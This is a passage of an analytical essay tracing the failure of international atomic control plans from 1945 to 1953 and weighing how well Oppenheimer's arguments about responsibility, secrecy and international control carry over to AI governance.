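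Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical point. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, questions arose so quickly that Groves called together leading project scientists to assess it. By that May, Oppenheimer was playing it down himself. In a lecture that opens his collection *The Open Mind* (Oppenheimer, 1955), he said that for a nation already working in the field the obstacle would be so slight as to be "a most dangerous illusion." Denaturing did not work out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think people could plausibly have seen at the time that it wouldn't. The case for ownership still holds without it, but the Authority would have had to run far more of the power industry, and governments would have had to give up more to it.

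### What carried over from the speech

| The speech, November 1945 | The report, March 1946 |
|---|---|
| An interim agreement, which the parties rewrite after a year or two | A lasting Authority under a charter, which takes over in stages and keeps revising the line between safe and dangerous work |
| A joint commission to develop power and research tools, free from review by heads of state | An Authority that also owns ores and plants, and answers in some degree to the United Nations and to governments |
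| Nations "more or less" force the exchange of scientists and students | The Authority recruits its staff internationally and lets outside experts take part in its work |
| Nobody makes bombs | Nations give up making bombs, but the United States decides later when to stop |

The report's general outlook comes straight from the speech. Like Oppenheimer with his "pilot plant," the consultants hoped that cooperation in this one field would set a pattern for others and might in time help end war. The report also keeps part of his idea of organic necessity. The consultants wrote that any attempt to suppress the spirit of inquiry was "doomed to failure," and that a good system should make use of scientists' curiosity as a jujitsu wrestler uses an opponent's weight. This is a better use of the idea than Oppenheimer had made in November, because it helps in designing an institution and doesn't excuse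 anyone.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also addressed what would happen if somebody cheated or the agreement collapsed, which the speech had ignored. It called for warning signs clear and early enough for other nations to act, alone or together. It also proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if governments seized whatever was on their own soil, none would have a large head start.

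The ban on making bombs was the proposal most weakened between the speech and the plan. In the letter that accompanied the report, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the scheme, or even when the Authority began work. The United States would also share its knowledge in stages. The consultants conceded, in a passage on disclosure that also appears in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), that sharing any of it could help a rival build a bomb sooner. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five. These precautions were reasonable for the United States, but to the Soviet Union they meant that the only country with bombs would keep making them while everyone else opened their mines to foreigners.

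### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch had the authority to change the plan, and the version he presented on 14 June 1946 included "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto in atomic matters. Two less prominent changes returned most mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step.

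The consultants wanted an authority with ownership powers because they did not think anyone should rely on a government's promise, and they kept inspection as a vital part of the system. Baruch added automatic punishment. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, oversimplifies this difference by contrasting a consultants' plan based on trust with a Baruch Plan based on enforcement.

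Oppenheimer did not want a veto over the Authority either. In his May lecture he agreed that it could not control atomic energy if a veto could halt its work. But he also pointed out that any nation could refuse to join, or leave later, and that the Authority would not survive if one did. Critics of Baruch made much the same point. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said that once a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. The ban on vetoes that Baruch insisted on was therefore of little practical use, but he had praised it so highly in public that he could hardly give it up.

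Wallace's other objection was more serious. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: the United States did not know what scientific progress it had made or what uranium it had. He argued that the plan asked the Soviet Union to disclose both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto."

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Nations would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Oppenheimer had objected to this kind of bare ban in the speech. The United States could not accept giving up its bombs before it could check on other countries' weapons. Historians think that the Soviet government knew this and made the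 offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration was also negotiating mainly for show. In December ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Meetings continued for years, but serious talks had ended by then, thirteen months after Oppenheimer's speech.

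### Was failure certain?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 to draw lessons for governing other powerful technologies. They worked mainly from existing histories, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. They treat the episode as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, so they look for evidence in how officials formed beliefs and made decisions. They acknowledge that they know much more about Washington than about Moscow.

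They conclude that the failure was "overdetermined," meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Any sequence of steps would have favoured one side at first. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw no reason to trade it away. Stalin was committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. They think better policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required something like Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, or two powers of equal strength.

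Zaidi and Dafoe say that these causes were interrelated, so a long list of them proves less than it seems to. The explanation depends mostly on Stalin, and their sources are thinnest on the Soviet side. Still, nobody has produced good evidence that he would have agreed.

Others think the Americans wasted a real chance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in its introduction to the letter it reprints as *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), calls the report an opportunity to avoid an arms race and notes that Baruch then amended its terms. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original plan and rejected Baruch's version at once. But the original also gave foreign geologists the right to enter any region and put Soviet uranium under international ownership, which would have been at least as hard for Stalin to accept as losing a veto. Better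 terms would have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing, though it's much less clear that they would have prevented one.

The argument for earlier talks is somewhat better. The evidence about Stalin's determination mostly concerns the months after the bombing of Hiroshima, which sped up the Soviet programme. Bohr had wanted to approach him before anyone used the bomb. An offer in 1944 would at least have come from an ally that had not yet destroyed two cities. That is a reason to regret that nobody made one, although Oppenheimer later saw no sign that Stalin would have responded.

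Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy harmed government, whereas Oppenheimer in 1945 had stressed its harm to science. Because Groves controlled the information, he could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts. Truman came to share his belief that the American monopoly would last a long time, but the scientists who expected a Soviet bomb within a few years were closer to the truth. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

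Zaidi and Dafoe draw a mixed lesson about technical experts. Scientists put international control on the agenda, and nobody else could have written such a detailed plan. But they mostly reacted to events, and both the spy scare and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. Officials also found them naive. The diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens," and Truman described Oppenheimer, after they met in October 1945, as a "cry-baby scientist." Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend time learning politics and finding allies. Oppenheimer had better access to officials than almost any other scientist, but it got his plan only as far as Baruch.

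### Oppenheimer's later judgement

Oppenheimer gave up hope of an early agreement sooner than many of his admirers. In September 1947 he told a group of American officers and diplomats that nobody could seriously expect the Soviet Union to accept the plan. Every country would have to give something up, but the Soviets would have to abandon the belief in inevitable conflict on which their state was based. Conant favoured a more limited bargain that would leave nuclear fuel in the ground and require less intrusion. Oppenheimer was "most reluctantly confident" that no such bargain would work. He wanted the United States to stay ahead in the meantime without ruling out international control later.

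Oppenheimer put only part of the blame on Moscow. In a 1948 article that Summerscales quotes, he called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but said Americans still had to ask why they had failed. He criticised them for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for preaching openness while guarding secrets. That December he told an audience in Rochester, New York, that openness about technical work was the one essential condition for security. He said there ought to be misgivings about the United States arming and keeping secrets, but he did not tell it to stop.

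In 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament that included Bush. The panel first urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, because a mutual ban on testing might still be possible and each side could detect the other's explosions without inspectors. The government tested the bomb on 1 November. In their final report, in January 1953, the panel members predicted that both powers would soon have enough bombs to ruin each other, however large the American lead was. They wrote that such a world might have "a strange stability," but that statesmen would have to decide against rash action every time. Oppenheimer had not described this future in his speech. The panel's main advice was that the government should tell Americans the basic facts of the arms race.

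Oppenheimer argued for this publicly that year in an article based on a February lecture. He compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle," each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He wanted the government to publish rough numbers of weapons, their probable effects and its own estimate of Soviet strength. He thought the Soviets already had this information and that it was safer if they did. Secrecy kept it from citizens and allies, and even officials who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with.

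In 1945 Oppenheimer had wanted nations to decide together what to keep secret. Now he was asking one government to disclose information unilaterally, though this was a modest step if the other side already knew it. It was also the only option he had left once there was no one to reach an agreement with. President Dwight Eisenhower liked the idea of candour, and his staff planned a publicity campaign around it, but he treated it separately from disarmament and came to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons.

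In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges concerned his Communist associations before and during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-man board found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed four to one in June, leaving him without access to secret information. Sixteen months earlier, in his lecture on candour, he had criticised two wartime leaders of the bomb project, one of them clearly Groves, for doubting the evidence of Soviet bombs. He had called their advice "unavailing" because they no longer had access to the secret information. The US Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision in December 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

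## Does the comparison with AI hold?

People who write about AI often mention Oppenheimer but seldom quote this speech. One exception is the physicist Michael Nielsen, who has worked on AI and spent part of the 1990s at Los Alamos. In August 2023 he spoke at a private screening of Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, to an audience that included many people who work on AI. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) cites Oppenheimer's speech in a footnote.

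According to *Michael Nielsen remarks on Oppenheimer*, a copy of Nielsen's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nielsen believed that Oppenheimer had felt a real need to build the bomb while the Nazis might get one. But Oppenheimer's reasons for continuing until Hiroshima sounded to Nielsen like "someone looking for self-justification." The two reasons he meant were that a scientist has to work on such a thing and that the technical problem is "too sweet."

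Only the first of these resembles anything in the speech. The other comes from Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, where he said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," a line that the technology site OODA Loop quotes. He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. In 1945 he had claimed that finding out what is possible is good, but here he was describing how an attractive problem gets people to act before they think, which is closer to a confession than a defence. His description was also untrue of the project as a whole, since Bohr, Franck and Szilard had all argued about what to do with the bomb before anyone tested it.

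Most other AI writing draws on the film or on Oppenheimer's reputation. Nolan said that AI scientists had told him they were having an "Oppenheimer moment," by which he meant that they feared what they had made. Gardels, in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, also uses the phrase for a government turning on a scientist who wants to cooperate with its rivals. He worries that this might happen to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called for cooperation with Chinese researchers in a speech to AI scientists in Beijing. For The Nation (2025), an Oppenheimer moment is a decision by senior officials to release a dangerous technology without proper safeguards, such as President Donald Trump's AI policy. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, an American legislator uses Oppenheimer's warnings to argue for regulating AI but does not quote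 the speech. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* opens with a quotation from Oppenheimer, but it comes from an address he gave in February 1946.

The speech contains very little remorse, though someone who knows Oppenheimer from the film will expect it. Its arguments about responsibility, openness and international control are more useful for thinking about AI than the idea of an "Oppenheimer moment" is, but some apply better than others.

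### Who is responsible?

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, March 2026) opens with the film's scene between Oppenheimer and Truman. Oppenheimer says he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman replies that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it, which is almost the opposite of the view ALAS had held.

With AI it is harder to separate building from using, because the company that builds a model usually also decides when to release it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She concedes that the companies' heads are not launching weapons, and that any harm would come later, from people who misuse the models. But each company head, like the president, is a single person making decisions that could affect millions.

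This seems a better comparison than the more common one between AI engineers and the Manhattan Project's scientists. According to an article from New York University's Stern School of Business, those scientists felt impotent because they had no authority to set limits. The head of an AI company has that authority, at least over the company's own models.

The three reasons Oppenheimer gave for the shock of the bomb apply unevenly to AI. One was how quickly frontier science had come to affect ordinary people. Some AI research now affects them at least as quickly, but the Modern War Institute essay points out that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread. Another was that scientists had made the weapons themselves, which he called largely accidental. AI companies, by contrast, deliberately employ researchers to turn their discoveries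 into products.

His remaining reason, the suddenness of the bomb's arrival, fits AI worst. Two explosions showed the whole world what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the public has encountered AI one version at a time. The same essay suggests that people may only gradually recognise even a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field). This weakens the comparison on the point Oppenheimer relied on most, since he hoped that a shock everyone had felt would make governments consider radical ideas.

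### Does anyone stop?

Oppenheimer said that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing," but Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, stopped in September 2026. He resigned with a public post saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He had worked there for four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

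Coxon could explain publicly why he left, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos, and Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. Rotblat left because the race with Germany was over, whereas the ongoing AI race was part of Coxon's reason for leaving. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so her headline is a little misleading in calling him a "whistleblower". But he expected pressure to race would force companies to cut corners, and he thought the fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive.

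Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed and who led the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Companies have also shelved or delayed models. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

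OpenAI's decision is compatible with what Oppenheimer called organic necessity, because the company had already built the model and learned what it could do, and held back only the release. Anthropic's delay is a better test because it postponed finding out what a model could do. But the company planned to start in January and continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

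A researcher can leave and a company can wait, but neither step has stopped the work. Oppenheimer's claim that scientists "cannot" stop is therefore wrong about individuals but, so far, roughly right about the field. His explanation, that scientists believe knowledge is good, does not fit very well. Coxon described competition, which is closer to the race with Germany. Nielsen recalled meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When he asked why they worked there, they said that in the meantime they got to have "a nice house and car." That is only one anecdote, but Oppenheimer's long list of motives for building the bomb did not include money.

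### What should stay secret?

Oppenheimer thought it was of the highest value to share knowledge with anyone who was interested. The argument against sharing some AI knowledge this way is that using it requires far fewer resources. In 1945 a country that learned how the bomb worked still needed uranium and very large factories to build one. A trained AI model is software, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The Scientific American article mentions an experiment in which a model designed 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours. Somebody would still have to make the chemicals. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), thought it uncertain whether risks of this kind were real or only hypothetical.

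Hatz (2025) found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars who study the bomb for lessons about AI also disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord pointed to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and argued that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argued, their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

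A case from December 2026 shows how hard Oppenheimer's principles are to apply. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to adopt these standards.

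Neither company mentioned Oppenheimer, and the comparison with his speech seems to be new. If scientists must share what they know with anyone who is interested, the companies fell short. But Oppenheimer did not ask the Army to publish the design of the bomb, and the companies had a better reason for secrecy than the Army did. People can replace weak cryptography, so the secret has to last only until they do, whereas a bomb design stays dangerous. This reason would be stronger if the companies had promised to publish their methods afterwards.

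They followed Oppenheimer's other principle less well, that secrecy about a common danger should not be decided unilaterally. People everywhere rely on this cryptography, but two American companies and their government decided what the rest of the world would learn. Britain's cyber security agency heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. When asked why the details were not public, the agency's technology chief said that was a question for the Americans. Oppenheimer had specifically objected to the United States handling the bomb alone or together with Britain.

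However, it is hard to see what else the companies could have done, and Oppenheimer had no advice for their situation. A wider consultation would have included governments that might have exploited the weaknesses before anyone could fix them, and no international body existed to manage it.

The secrecy also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. On the Monday, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On the Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades because of what AI companies had told it privately. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and by Saturday a US official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

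The secret may not last long either. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. By announcing that the weaknesses exist, they also gave their rivals a valuable clue, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed physicists everywhere that a bomb would work.

### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and checked their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear field, and sorted them by the problem they addressed.

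| Problem | Nuclear history used | Some of the lessons for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Wartime secrecy, the scientists' warnings and the plans of 1946 | Radical proposals can get a hearing for a short time; plans that lock in one country's lead look unfair to its rivals |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rivals might deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure |
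| International institutions and agreements | Inspection bodies and arms control treaties | Chips are easier to monitor than software |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power, and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz found that these authors use the nuclear analogy in three ways. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states. They draw warnings from past failures, above all the Baruch Plan. They also use it to make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously. Oppenheimer's speech is most useful for this last purpose, although a proposal that governments once took seriously can still be a bad one.

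The way Hatz selected the works probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Sceptics who think the comparison is a waste of time have little reason to write a detailed study of nuclear history, so her criteria would have excluded many of them.

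### The objections

Horowitz and Kahn, who are among the sceptics, argue against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Both Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have suggested the agency as a model. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. A few countries can also keep plutonium and enriched uranium from the rest, but AI has no ingredient they can control in this way. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates their production. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse chips. Finally, a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI can be more or less useful. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set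 standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

AI's lack of a controllable ingredient would most weaken a plan modelled on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, whose proposed Authority depended on owning the world's uranium. It matters less for the speech, because Oppenheimer's four proposals did not mention materials. The claim that AI's usefulness increases only by degrees looks weaker than it did in June 2025, because whoever knows how to break a widely used form of cryptography has a capability that others lack, even if their AI is only slightly better. Horowitz and Kahn do allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

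Gibbons worries about the analogy's effect on policy. She notes that a 2024 report to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." She thinks the government instead needs time to deal with the dangers. Wright and the report used the Manhattan Project as a model for winning a race, while Oppenheimer, speaking after it had succeeded, told its scientists that no country could handle the result alone.

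Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, but replies that the differences can be instructive too. If a policy worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI, it is useful to know why. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not help Hassabis or Altman much, because a new agency has to resemble the one it is modelled on. Hatz's argument also makes the analogy very hard to refute, since both similarities and differences count in its favour.

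### Vested interests and a ban

Oppenheimer thought atomic energy was a promising field for cooperation partly because few people outside the United States had a stake in it yet. This part of his argument fits AI worst. The US government had paid for the Manhattan Project and owned its plants. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. An international authority over AI would have to take control from shareholders as well as governments, and many AI researchers own shares.

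Oppenheimer's proposal that "no bombs be made" also has no clear equivalent for AI. A bomb is an object with one purpose. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), there are hard lines between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, because a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but AI has no such line. The nuclear lines are less clear than this suggests, since France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel. But the contrast is largely right, because the same AI model can write business software and look for ways to break into it.

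Governments could ban superintelligence itself, but they might not be able to tell if someone had built it. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, probably nothing comparable would reveal a superintelligence. A narrower ban is easier to define. For example, the United States and China have both committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this restricts almost no AI development.

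The closest equivalent may be a limit on the computing power that anyone can use to train a model. As with the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's rule on uranium mines, inspectors would look for large unlicensed collections of chips and would not have to prove what the owner intended. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviewed, thinks that checking compliance with AI treaties could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Others warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls may come too late once somebody has released a trained model. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit out of date, so Oppenheimer's first proposal, an interim agreement that the parties rewrite every year or two, might suit AI better than it suited the bomb.
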